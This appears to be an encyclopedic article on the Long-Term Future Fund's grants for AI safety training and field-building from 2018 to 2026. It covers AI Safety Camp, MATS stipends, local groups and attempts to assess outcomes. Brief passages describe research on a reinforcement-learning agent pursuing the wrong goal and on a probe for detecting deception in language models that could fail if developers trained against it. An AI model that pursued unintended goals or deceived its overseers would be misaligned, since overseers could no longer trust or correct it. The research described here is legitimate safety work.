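# Long-Term Future Fund grants for AI safety training and field-building, 2018 to 2026

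## How the fund worked and why it paid for training

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It ran from 2017 to August 2026 under EA Funds, a grantmaking project housed at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is one of the main organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. When the fund closed, EA Funds counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 a grant. Only part of that total went to training and field-building (work that adds people or skills to a field rather than doing its research). The fund also supported research, forecasting, videos about AI, work on pandemics and a campaign for better voting methods in American elections.

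### From the common pot to a payment

Donors paid into a common pot and let a small committee of fund managers choose the grants. One reason to give this way was the tax deduction. In the Long-Term Future Fund's (2020) public question session that December, fund manager Oliver Habryka explained that individuals and very new organisations often lack charity status, so donors who pay them directly get no deduction. CEA had set up a way for donors to support them and still get one. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), about 40% of the money had historically come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a far larger foundation that also paid for AI safety work directly.

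Anyone could apply. The fund initially took applications in three rounds a year, but began accepting them at any time under Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021. With this change, applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and grants rose from 34 to 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023). The managers who read the applications generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, and EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

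One manager took the lead on each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold, which for years lay between 2.0 and 2.5. An enthusiastic minority could therefore get a grant approved that most of the committee would not have chosen, provided nobody objected strongly. By 2023, though, a single manager was judging most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer, so there were often few scores to average. The managers' choices were formally recommendations. According to the fund's April 2019 report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), CEA then checked that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that CEA could practically make the payment.

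The part-time arrangement was deliberate. Parikh, who led the fund at the end, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they were funding. Such people know the field but are also busy, and Bergal thought the arrangement poorly suited to the number of applications. A former manager who commented on her post worried instead about money moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

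Outsiders know these decisions mostly through payout reports, the fund's public accounts of its grants, which mix the views of managers and grantees. In 2019 the manager keenest on a grant wrote its summary, so the reports lean towards the case in favour, although the managers recorded their doubts fairly freely. The grantee supplied the one-line description beside each grant, which states what they intended to do. Some reports also quote applications at length. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report quotes one that predicted work "of high value" from an $80,000 project on the structure of AI risk. Habryka called the same project "quite high-level and vague" and mainly expected it to give some promising researchers more time to think.

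The fund's reports sometimes mix applicants' claims with the managers' own judgments. Two Cambridge researchers applied for an assistant to help draw lessons from the pandemic, and wrote that they hoped for lasting change in global attitudes to catastrophic risk. That hope also appeared in the fund's list of highlights, but Bergal wrote later in the report that shaping such narratives would be very difficult. Some grants do not appear at all. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted in *April 2023*, a report on the sixteen months to that April, that 52 grantees, who had received $1.41 million in total, had asked for no public write-up.

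### The steps into the field

In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024), the fund manager Linch Zhang described the problem that training grants address. Zhang put three question marks between a talented person who wants to work on catastrophic risk and a person doing useful research. People in the field often call these missing steps the talent pipeline. The table lists them, with examples from the May 2021 report and the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report.

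| Step | What the newcomer does | Whom the fund paid | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Meets the ideas in a reading group, student group or workshop | The group or its organisers | $60,000 to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative; $26,300 for workshops for science students run from Cambridge |
| Trial project | Tries a small research question | The programme or a participant | $85,000 to AI Safety Camp; $3,273 to David Reber for a project he planned to do there |
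| Mentored research | Works under an experienced researcher | A student or a supervisor | $250,000 to Amon Elders for a doctorate; up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new lab at Cambridge |
| Bridge | Keeps working between one post and the next | The individual | $7,900 to Charlie Rogers-Smith; $60,000 to Adam Shimi |
| Job | Joins a research organisation | Usually nobody, since the employer pays | An exception: $48,000 for research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley |

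Few people take every step in order, and a single grant can serve two of them. Rogers-Smith was finishing a master's degree in statistics at Oxford and wanted to spend a year with a research group there while he applied for doctorates. The managers thought the group's professor was better placed than they were to judge the plan. They understood that the group could pay for it, but not immediately, so the $7,900 covered the time until it could. Shimi already had a doctorate, in the theory of distributed computing, and had been writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wanted a job at an organisation but could not find one during the pandemic. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was giving him about an hour of guidance a week. Hubinger was a guest manager at the fund that round and did not vote on the grant.

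Shimi received a career-transition grant, which paid for a person to study or do research while moving into the field. By 2024 the fund was giving fewer of these grants to people at the very start of their careers, because structured courses and programmes had taken over some of the early steps. Zhang described a move towards mid-career people and those who already had some training, such as scholars from MATS, a mentored research programme. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund.

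### The case for paying

The case for paying for training was that AI safety lacked skilled people. The managers said in 2020 that plenty of people wanted to enter the field but had few places to learn. Adam Gleave, a fund manager who was then doing a doctorate in AI safety at Berkeley, estimated in the Long-Term Future Fund's question session that most organisations in the field could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still supervising newcomers properly. At those rates an organisation takes roughly two and a half to seven years to double in size. More applicants would let it hire better people, but not necessarily more of them. Every successful way of teaching research that Gleave had seen was a form of apprenticeship, and he doubted that using senior researchers' time more cleverly could more than double the rate of growth.

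A capable person might be two years from a job offer with no obvious way to spend that time. Employers were cautious about hiring because letting people go is bad for morale and probation takes up supervisors' time. A grant moved that risk to the fund and gave the person some work to show employers. Gleave saw this as a stopgap. His median guess was that within three to seven years the organisations' growth would outstrip the supply of newcomers, and he expected the share of grants going to individuals to fall eventually.

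The managers disagreed about how long people should work alone. Gleave thought most people did better inside an organisation, where they had structure and mentors, while some colleagues worried more about bad incentives in universities and company labs. One participant in the session objected that the founders of the existing safety organisations had had no mentors in AI safety themselves. That is true, but it leaves out everyone who tried the same thing and failed.

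Bergal thought "paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety" was an excellent use of money, because if the person turned out to be good, the fund had in some sense paid for a lifetime of research. On this view, the grants can be worthwhile overall even if most of them fail.

The fund also made small grants that few other funders would make. Habryka said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. EA Funds argued in 2026 that a first $25,000 often decides whether a new organisation runs a pilot at all. Zhang estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work, and that many of the people doing it could earn $200,000 to $500,000 a year as software engineers. Zhang and EA Funds were both asking for donations when they wrote, and neither said how many pilots or careers had depended on a small grant.

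Fund managers occasionally tried to put a dollar value on a grant's benefit. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Gleave considered a top-up for an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford with a stipend of £15,000 a year. He estimated that an extra $20,000 a year, spent on things like a home office and a cleaner, might free two to eight hours a week for research, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, Gleave would gladly pay $50, would weakly favour paying $100, and leaned against paying $200. He added that the right price could be four times higher or lower depending on the person.

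### Would it have happened anyway?

The lifetime of research Bergal described counts as a return on a grant only if the person would not have done it otherwise. The difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it is called counterfactual impact. Gleave wrote that it was "quite rare" for the fund to truly change someone's career by paying for a doctorate, because most talented researchers find the money elsewhere, for instance from a supervisor's grants. He expected that the fund had most often just helped people start a doctorate sooner.

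Other grants appear to have the same problem. When the fund backed Krueger's lab, its managers thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably support the lab too, and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of whatever that fund gave. If the managers were right, the lab would have received much of the money anyway. The grant to Rogers-Smith probably paid for time rather than a place.

The fund nevertheless claimed a large role. Zhang believed that many people now doing useful work on existential risk "owe a sizable fraction of their career start to LTFF", and invited readers to test this by searching online for the names of junior researchers they respected together with the fund's name. This search would find grantees who succeeded but miss those who left the field, and it would not show who would have succeeded without the grant.

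The fund also did not collect the evidence that could settle the matter. Grantees had to report how they had spent the money, and managers looked closely at past work when someone applied for renewal. Otherwise, managers reviewed past grants only informally. Many grants were too small for a detailed evaluation to be worth the effort, and in 2020 the managers were not making formal forecasts that they could later check against results.

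### Who applies, and who gets hurt

Adverse selection is a related difficulty. If universities and governments fund the strong candidates, a disproportionate number of applicants to a small fund will have already been rejected elsewhere. This was a big reason Gleave hesitated to fund doctorates. He supported Elders because applying to the fund didn't suggest weakness in his case. As a foreign student after Brexit, Elders was ineligible for most British funding, and he ended up with five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge.

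Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection*, described anonymised cases in which the earlier rejection was informative. Another grantmaker had turned down one applicant over serious doubts about their professional competence in a sensitive field. Some donors had funded projects because they felt sure the LTFF would fund them, when the LTFF had already rejected them. In one counterexample, a second funder went ahead while Zhang was still looking into minor warning signs about an applicant, and as far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true.

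A commenter from the prediction-market company Manifold used invented numbers to argue that funders should worry less about backing harmful projects. If one project in 100 did 1,000 units of good, four did 100 units of harm each and the rest did nothing, funding them all would produce a net gain of 600 units, while a strict filter might reject the one good project. The disagreement is about how much harm the worst projects do. If two projects did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything would produce a net loss of 1,000 units, and careful selection would be very valuable.

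The managers thought the harms from training programmes could be fairly bad. Gleave argued that a field's early members shape who joins later, since people tend to recruit people like themselves. He would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work than eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but a larger group spends more effort on communication, and a field's reputation depends partly on its average member. Bergal's example was outreach to school pupils. If one large project went badly, parents would be much slower to trust the next. Habryka, writing in September 2020 about a grant for educational videos, thought there was at least a 5% chance that any growth in the alignment field would be bad at that time. However, one manager estimated that caution about serious harm affected fewer than a tenth of the fund's decisions, though more in community building.

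Habryka applied the worry to AI Safety Camp in 2019. Because Europe had few other openings for people interested in alignment, he thought the camp and the people around it might become the field's main base there, and that the damage could last for years if they were not good enough. That shortage was also one of his reasons for recommending the grant.

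## 2018 to 2021: AI Safety Camp and the first training grants

Sempere recalled in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) that the fund's first two rounds went mostly to established organisations, with little public explanation. Nick Beckstead led the fund during those rounds. The next committee, which included Habryka, made more grants, took more risks and explained its reasons at much greater length.

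The change was only partial at first. Of the $95,500 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) round, $50,000 still went to two established organisations. Another $21,000 paid for the second year of an AI safety summer school, and about $4,500 paid for an AI safety "unconference" (an event whose participants set the agenda) alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The managers relied heavily on what they already knew about the people involved. They wanted to finish before the end-of-year giving season and had more than 50 applications from smaller projects. They would have liked to give those projects about $250,000, but they had only about $120,000 to spend and too little time to evaluate everything that looked promising.

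An unexpected donation of about $715,000 made the next round nine times as large. That round included the fund's first grant to AI Safety Camp.

### Four grants to AI Safety Camp

The camp's organisers asked for $25,000 for their third edition, near Madrid. Small groups would work online for several weeks on a narrow research question and then spend nine days together in person. Experts from AI safety organisations would help improve the proposals. The organisers argued that established researchers had no time to supervise many students, so a camp should use their time sparingly. This made the camp cheap, but participants would see little of the people best able to teach them.

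In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, Habryka wrote that past participants had told him broadly good things about AI Safety Camp. He didn't know the organisers well and wasn't sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps. The shortage of openings in Europe and the camp's low cost relative to the good it might do persuaded him.

Habryka worried most about conflict. Reviews of past camps suggested that quarrels had spoiled the experience for many participants, and he thought a more serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real damage. Nicole Ross of CEA's EA Grants, a separate programme that had considered funding the camp, was concerned that very able participants might leave with a low opinion of the field if the others were much weaker, and that any harassment at a residential event could hurt people and the field's reputation. Habryka wanted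 to talk with the organisers much more before renewing the grant.

He never had that conversation, because the camp applied again in the next round, sooner than he had expected. The fund's managers were generally short of time. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in 2021, guessed that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate well, which was at least a week's work for the part-time managers.

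The second grant, in August 2019, was $41,000 for a camp of 25 to 30 people, or roughly $1,400 to $1,600 per person. The organisers credited earlier camps with two conference papers, several pieces of software and about ten blog posts, and with speeding several people's entry into the field. They acknowledged that they could not easily tell what would have happened without the camps. Habryka said he felt less certain about this grant than any other he had recommended that round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

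By now his biggest concern was mentorship, because he thought much of the value of a research retreat came from contact with experienced researchers. Everyone at the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, which he took as a very good sign, but he saw no evidence that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. The organisers planned to bring experienced researchers to a workshop where participants would choose their topics, which made him more hopeful. But after approving the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had gathered was about another event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which shared some organisers with the camp. He wrote that he would not fund another camp "without spending significantly more time investigating the program".

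Habryka wrote in the same report that he backed projects despite many doubts because they were often among the only ones doing a kind of work he considered important, and he wanted that kind of work to receive more money.

Three months later the fund gave $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. Habryka (2019) reported that he had contacted more past participants, that their answers were "overall, quite positive", and that he now thought such events mattered more than he had supposed. His reasoning was otherwise mostly unchanged. He did not say how many people had replied, whether the mentoring had improved, or whether he had since spoken with the organisers. The fund was reorganising at the time and kept all its write-ups short, so he may have checked more than he wrote down. Judging by the published account, however, his investigation fell well short of the thorough one he had promised.

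The Toronto money was meant to cover participants' room and board, according to AI Safety Camp's call for applicants, but they may never have needed it. Toronto was due to follow three European camps, and Ellen (2025), one of the camp's organisers, recalled that the fourth edition had to move online when the pandemic struck. Ellen considered the third and fourth editions the camp's worst, and said both ran on "a shoestring budget". The third was the Spanish camp that the fund had supported in April 2019, and Ellen was burned out at the time. Ellen, who was raising money for a new edition when writing this, argued that steadier funding would make for better camps.

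The fund's fourth grant, in 2021, was $85,000, almost as much as the first three together. This time Habryka did look harder, partly because the fund had become the camp's "most central and reliable funder". As he described in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, he surveyed some past participants and talked with alumni who had since done promising work. He found that:

- Some alumni said they had benefited very substantially, and none had noticed any substantial harm.
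- Everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less useful than whatever they would have done instead.
- The lack of mentorship did not seem to have improved much.

He also concluded that newcomers wanted more events of this kind than existed. The camp was therefore not crowding out a better event, and nobody seemed likely to start one if it closed.

These answers ease concerns about harm, especially after the earlier reports of conflict, but they are weaker evidence that the camp was beneficial. Habryka did not publish the number of replies, and alumni who have gone on to do promising work are the most likely to speak well of the camp. Participants can only guess whether they would have entered the field without it, though they can judge whether they spent their time well. The fund gave the camp more money mainly because the risks looked smaller and there seemed to be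 fewer alternatives, although Habryka's main criticism of the programme still stood.

### A team from the 2021 camp

AI Safety Camp described six teams at its four-month online edition that year. Only two listed a research mentor, which fits Habryka's complaint. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau formed one of the teams without a mentor, and Lauro Langosco worked with them as an external collaborator.

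They studied reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. An objective robustness failure occurs when such a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The team demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was usually at the end of the level. When the team placed it at random instead, the trained system ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which had matched the intended goal only while the coin was there.

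*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) was the only published paper that the camp listed for its six teams, and a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted it. In a post about the experiments, Koch, Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the result might already seem obvious to many alignment researchers, but they hoped a concrete example would draw attention to the problem and give others a starting point.

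The fund probably paid for part of this edition. Ellen wrote that the camp received $85,000 from the fund and $35,000 from another funder in 2021, but did not say which edition the money was for. The fund dated its payment 2 April, and the team posted its paper on 28 May, so a four-month camp had very likely started before the money arrived. The organisers may already have been counting on the grant, or may have spent some of it on a later camp.

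Another team has a firmer link to the fund. David Reber had his own small grant from the fund to work at the camp with the researcher Michael Cohen, and the camp's summary lists him on a team that Cohen mentored. They worked on a cautious system that asks a safe mentor for help when it is unsure. Cohen's original design was impractical in all but very simple settings, so the team devised a variant, which avoided risky moves in a small grid world. Hubinger had recommended the grant despite doubting that the original design's guarantees would hold in modern deep learning. He expected Reber to learn from the project and perhaps go on to theoretical work that Hubinger found more exciting.

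Langosco, who later became a manager of the fund, came to the project from outside the team, and nothing in the record shows that he needed the camp to begin such work. The fifth author, Lee Sharkey, is better evidence that the camp helped, because Sharkey belonged to a different team at the same edition and may well have met the others through the camp. The project was an unusually visible success among the 74 teams that AI Safety Camp counted over its first eight editions.

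### Self-study, student programmes and a university lab

The fund also paid individuals to teach themselves. Orpheus Lummis, who had co-organised the unconference, received $10,000 in April 2019 to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning. The plan included studying textbooks, building well-known learning algorithms from scratch and perhaps attending AI Safety Camp. Habryka argued that people on an ordinary academic path might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable, which he generally thought harmful. He had not had time to check Lummis's references, and was comfortable with that mainly because the grant was the smallest of the round.

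Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, received the same amount that August for computing power, conferences and living in Oxford during vacations. He had a stronger record, having co-written a paper on mesa-optimisation, in which a trained AI system itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly one its developers did not intend. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous twelve months, though he did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed.

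Another grant that round gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year improving technical skills. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended it, disclosed that Lynn was living with him at the time, and the report included a second opinion from Habryka, who also knew Lynn. Both managers cited Lynn's results in mathematics competitions. The grant shows how a small committee could end up funding people its members already knew.

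In April 2019 the fund paid $17,900 for a two-day workshop where Europeans interested in AI governance could learn about the field and get career advice. Helen Toner, the manager who wrote up the grant, agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter. In 2021 a summer programme in Switzerland received $34,064 to support up to ten students for six weeks, or about $3,400 each if all the places filled. Gooen trusted the organisers to run it safely, but was less sure how many promising students at Swiss universities would not already be going to a competing programme elsewhere.

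Gooen thought the $60,000 for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was "a fairly easy bet". The initiative had 12 undergraduate affiliates and ran a research fellowship, an annual conference and a course on preventing human extinction. The first version of MATS was later named after it. Open Philanthropy already funded the initiative, and both Open Philanthropy and the organisation handling the grant wanted it to have a wider range of funders. Gooen recognised that a second funder would add little independence if the fund simply followed Open Philanthropy's judgment about which groups deserved money.

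The largest of these grants, up to $200,000, went to Krueger's new lab at Cambridge. Gleave knew of only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain a research community. Elsewhere, students who cared about safety often ended up working on something unrelated. Gleave had advised applicants to prioritise the quality of a doctoral programme over the chance to work on topics they thought important, and more safety labs would make that choice easier. He estimated that graduates of such a lab would save six months to a year of reading and thinking after their doctorates.

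Gleave thought the biggest benefit might be less direct. Many people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, and a university lab could reach the much larger number of AI researchers with no connection to that movement. This depended on the university, because he expected applicant quality to fall sharply outside the top 20 or so. He would have been even more excited about Stanford or MIT.

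Because the money was unrestricted, Krueger could make quick offers to students, possibly including some the fund would not have chosen. Gleave thought Krueger was at least as well placed as the fund to judge them. Gleave also acknowledged that there might soon be so many senior researchers that one more lab would matter much less. Even then, he believed the grant's short-term benefits were "(barely)" enough to meet the fund's bar.

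### The price of an extra hour

Gleave's estimate for topping up a doctoral student's income was more exact than most of the fund's reasoning. Over a working year of about 50 weeks, the two to eight extra hours a week that he expected $20,000 to buy come to:

- 2 × 50 = 100 hours, at $200 an hour
- 8 × 50 = 400 hours, at $50 an hour

At $100 an hour, the highest price Gleave favoured, the grant has to free 200 hours a year, or four a week. It therefore looks worthwhile over most of his range of hours and doubtful near the bottom. That range is the weakest part of the estimate, because Gleave guessed it and nobody measured the hours. His prices were for a typical junior researcher, and he was willing to pay somewhat more for people already doing research.

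The calculation estimates the value of extra work from someone already in the field, not of adding a new person. Gleave recognised that doctoral students who applied for a top-up would very probably stay in the field anyway. Funding a doctorate from the start should matter more, but he had found that the best candidates usually got that money elsewhere. He thought top-ups might still help indirectly, since a stronger record during a doctorate leads to better jobs. The prospect of a top-up might also encourage people who have families, or who would be giving up good salaries, to start a doctorate.

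This student had not yet published anything aimed directly at AI safety. Gleave estimated about a 25% chance that the student would not move towards such work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

### How the early grants turned out

Sempere made the first public attempt to check results across many grants, and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done so already. The review took the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which had given grantees at least two years to produce something. For each grantee, Sempere ran a brief search of Google and two online forums where people in the field post their work, and judged how the project had gone. It left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came out as follows:

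| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, and they account for 41% of the money. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40% and found it disappointing at first, but noted that it might be about right for a fund that accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. If all six grants in the last row of the table succeeded, the share would rise to 74%. Sempere followed up on some grantees who had left little trace online and found that a few had work that was unpublished or hard to find.

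This method is particularly weak for training grants, because a search can find a paper or a video but not what somebody learned. One of the two ratings Sempere published in detail was for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. Sempere kept most individual ratings private to avoid hurting people with judgments that might be wrong, so any rating of the camp's first grant is not public. The camp's other three grants came after the period under review.

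Sempere also noticed that grantees did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. Selecting for that experience would favour people who could afford to start unpaid, but training grants are largely for people who have not started yet.

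## 2022 to 2024: MATS scholars, local groups and a tighter budget

By 2022 the fund was funding training on a much larger scale than in the rounds Sempere had reviewed. Bergal and colleagues reported on the sixteen months from January 2022, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on the next eleven. The monthly figures and averages below are calculated from their totals.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
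|---|---|---|
| Money recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Recommended per month | $813,000 | $572,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average payment | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The average payment barely changed, so the fund responded to having less money by making fewer grants rather than smaller ones. The increase in applications explains little of the fall in the acceptance rate. The fund received 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, and its managers decided on about 75 a month in the second period.

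### Why the money ran short

At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar for approval because less money was available overall for this kind of work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, had collapsed that November. The new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in the year.

The fund then ran low on money. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $992,871 left on 3 July. It was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, and donors eventually used the full amount.

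The fund put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants its managers thought good enough to make, until it knew how much it would raise. Bergal expected to make several of them once the fundraising was over. In the meantime, the applicants had no decision to plan around. One person who had applied at the end of April commented publicly that they had emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised. Its median response time over the previous sixteen months had been 29 days.

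The funding bar rose several more times and peaked around September 2023. By spring 2024, donations had lowered it to about its early 2023 level.

### How MATS worked and who paid for it

When the fund first backed MATS, the programme lasted eight weeks and its seven mentors, including Hubinger, took part from a shared office in Berkeley. By 2023 it had 15 mentors. MATS therefore offered regular contact with experienced researchers, which Habryka had found missing at AI Safety Camp.

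Parikh wrote that newcomers had previously found mentors mostly informally, sometimes by emailing strangers or meeting people at conferences. MATS generally had many more qualified applicants than places, and the vast majority of its scholars described the experience as positive. Parikh was puzzled that research organisations did not run larger internship programmes of their own. The most likely reason seemed to be that MATS ran such programmes better than most organisations would on a first attempt, partly because it often found scholars somewhere to live and put a lot of work into their community.

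One clear advantage of an internship, though, is that it can lead directly to a job with a manager. MATS scholars had fewer direct routes to such jobs, and many applied to the LTFF for money to continue their projects.

The fund also paid for some of the programme itself. It gave $316,000 in June 2022 and another $27,000 to Victor Warlop for managing the first two cohorts. The second payment was retroactive, so it probably had little effect on whether those cohorts took place, although the prospect of being paid later might encourage someone to start a programme without funding.

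Open Philanthropy paid much more of the core cost. Its grants for the second, third and fourth cohorts were about $1.01 million, $1.54 million and $1.24 million, a total of about $3.79 million. That total is a minimum because Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* mentions a separate Open Philanthropy grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for the fourth cohort.

### What an extra month cost

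The fund's extension stipends usually lasted three to six months. The monthly rates varied widely:

| Scholar | Project | Amount | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhay Sheshadri | Preventing misuse of language models | $15,075 | 4 | $3,769 |
| Shashwat Goel | Removing dangerous knowledge from AI systems | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Sparse coding, a way to interpret language models | $35,923 | 6 | $5,987 |
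| Matt MacDermott | Agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems | $24,000 | 3 | $8,000 |
| Arjun Panickssery | Whether language models recognise their own writing | $34,100 | 4 | $8,525 |
| Yoav Tzfati | Testing debate as a way to supervise AI | $62,150 | 4 | $15,538 |

The managers often aimed to pay about 70% of what the person would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live. By that rule, MacDermott's $96,000 a year implies an industry salary of about $137,000, and Cunningham's roughly $72,000 implies about $103,000. Computing costs, which the short descriptions rarely separate from living costs, may also explain some of the variation.

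The managers wanted to pay enough to keep able people from taking jobs in industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover expenses such as health insurance and payroll taxes. After FTX collapsed, he was unsure whether the fund should pay much less so that it could better survive the next shock, even though it would lose some talented people.

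### Counting the MATS grants

Across the two payout reports, 27 published grants name MATS in their descriptions. They come to $1,293,143:

- $343,000 in two grants for the programme and its manager.
- $31,185 in three grants to people preparing for MATS or about to start a project there.
- $918,958 in 22 grants to scholars who were continuing their research.

This is about 7% of everything the fund recommended over the two periods. The true share is almost certainly higher, because some grantees who had been through MATS did not mention it. The count also leaves out a $3,600 grant from February 2022 for a mentorship programme with Hubinger that resembles MATS but is not called MATS. Over the same periods, 65 grantees asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. The lists end in April 2024, while EA Funds' *Grants Database* continues into 2025.

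Even so, it is fairly clear that Open Philanthropy paid for most of the training and the LTFF paid many scholars to continue afterwards.

### What the scholars did next

The largest of the 22 grants was $167,480 for a team of four to spend six months on a project they had begun at MATS, or just under $7,000 per person per month. They were looking inside language models for a signal of whether the model treats a statement as true. An earlier method had searched for a signal that obeys a simple rule of probability:

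P(q) + P(not q) = 1

If the signal gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it has to give the statement's negation 0.1. The team proposed to look at two statements at once, which adds rules. For instance, "p and q" can't be more probable than p alone.

Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed the application, thought the work might help people notice when an AI system was being deceptive, but would not help them fix it. He expected the detector to fail if developers trained the system against it. He noted that nobody on the team had an established research record. Strong references from the alignment researcher John Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who had led the work on the original method, made him much more excited, and he wanted to see what the team could do.

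While Jessica Rumbelow was at MATS, she and Matthew Watkins discovered strings of text that made language models behave strangely. In March 2023 the fund gave her $195,000 for the first year of Leap Laboratories, a company she founded to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system). Matthew Gray, who managed the grant, said his enthusiasm rested mainly on her MATS research.

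Cunningham's project produced the best-known result. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which is hard to read because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea that a person can recognise.

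Cunningham and his collaborators found that many of the features did, and published the result in September 2023 as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The fund dated the extension stipend October, so some of that money probably went to later work. But it had also given Cunningham $20,000 for six months in October 2022, and had been paying his collaborator Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years.

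The AI company Anthropic published similar research around the same time. Zhang, who was not an expert in the field, thought the two efforts together were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft of this assessment strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's results were convincing enough for others to build on, but that the independent results had not settled whether the method was worth pursuing. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming.

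Whoever is right, the field would have had the method at about the same time without the fund's grantees. The stronger argument for the grants is that they trained people. Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders.

The success also made similar grants harder to get. Other funders and employers had become more interested in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to explain a model's behaviour step by step, so the fund decided to be stricter with applications in that area.

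The managers also began comparing other newcomers with MATS graduates. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, they compared him with the MATS graduates they would only just fund. They thought he was more self-motivated than the median graduate and better at finding his own research directions. He would probably get less mentoring in alignment, but a university would give him more social support than independent research would. Mukobi published several papers and won places on four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He finished the master's early, so he didn't need all the money. He had founded Stanford's AI alignment group before the grant, so it is difficult to say how much of this would have happened anyway.

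### Local groups and other programmes

The fund also continued to support other training programmes. In March 2022 it gave $110,000 for a four-day summer school in Prague with 150 places, or about $730 a place. A year later it gave $100,000 so that PIBBSS, a fellowship that applies ideas about natural intelligence to AI safety, could take six more fellows, at nearly $17,000 each. It also gave $234,121 for a trial of a new organisation in London, whose stated aim was to multiply the number of AI safety researchers by ten.

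Grants to local groups were mostly smaller:

- **Sweden:** $10,000 in October 2022 for Jonas Hallgren to spend four months setting up groups that would cover three universities.
- **Canada:** $87,000 in May 2022 for Wyatt Tessari to connect and expand the country's AI safety community, and $17,000 for another three months in February 2023.
- **South Africa:** $12,000 in June 2023 for Benjamin Sturgeon to spend four months on his own research and on reading groups, student projects and hackathons.
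- **Philippines:** $61,460 in December 2023 for WhiteBox Research to pilot a training programme in Manila on mechanistic interpretability.

The Manila grant paid for the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff for nine months, at about $3,600 per full-time worker per month, less than half MacDermott's rate. Neither payout report gives results for any of these four efforts. The managers checked renewals closely, so the second Canadian grant is a weak sign that the first went reasonably well.

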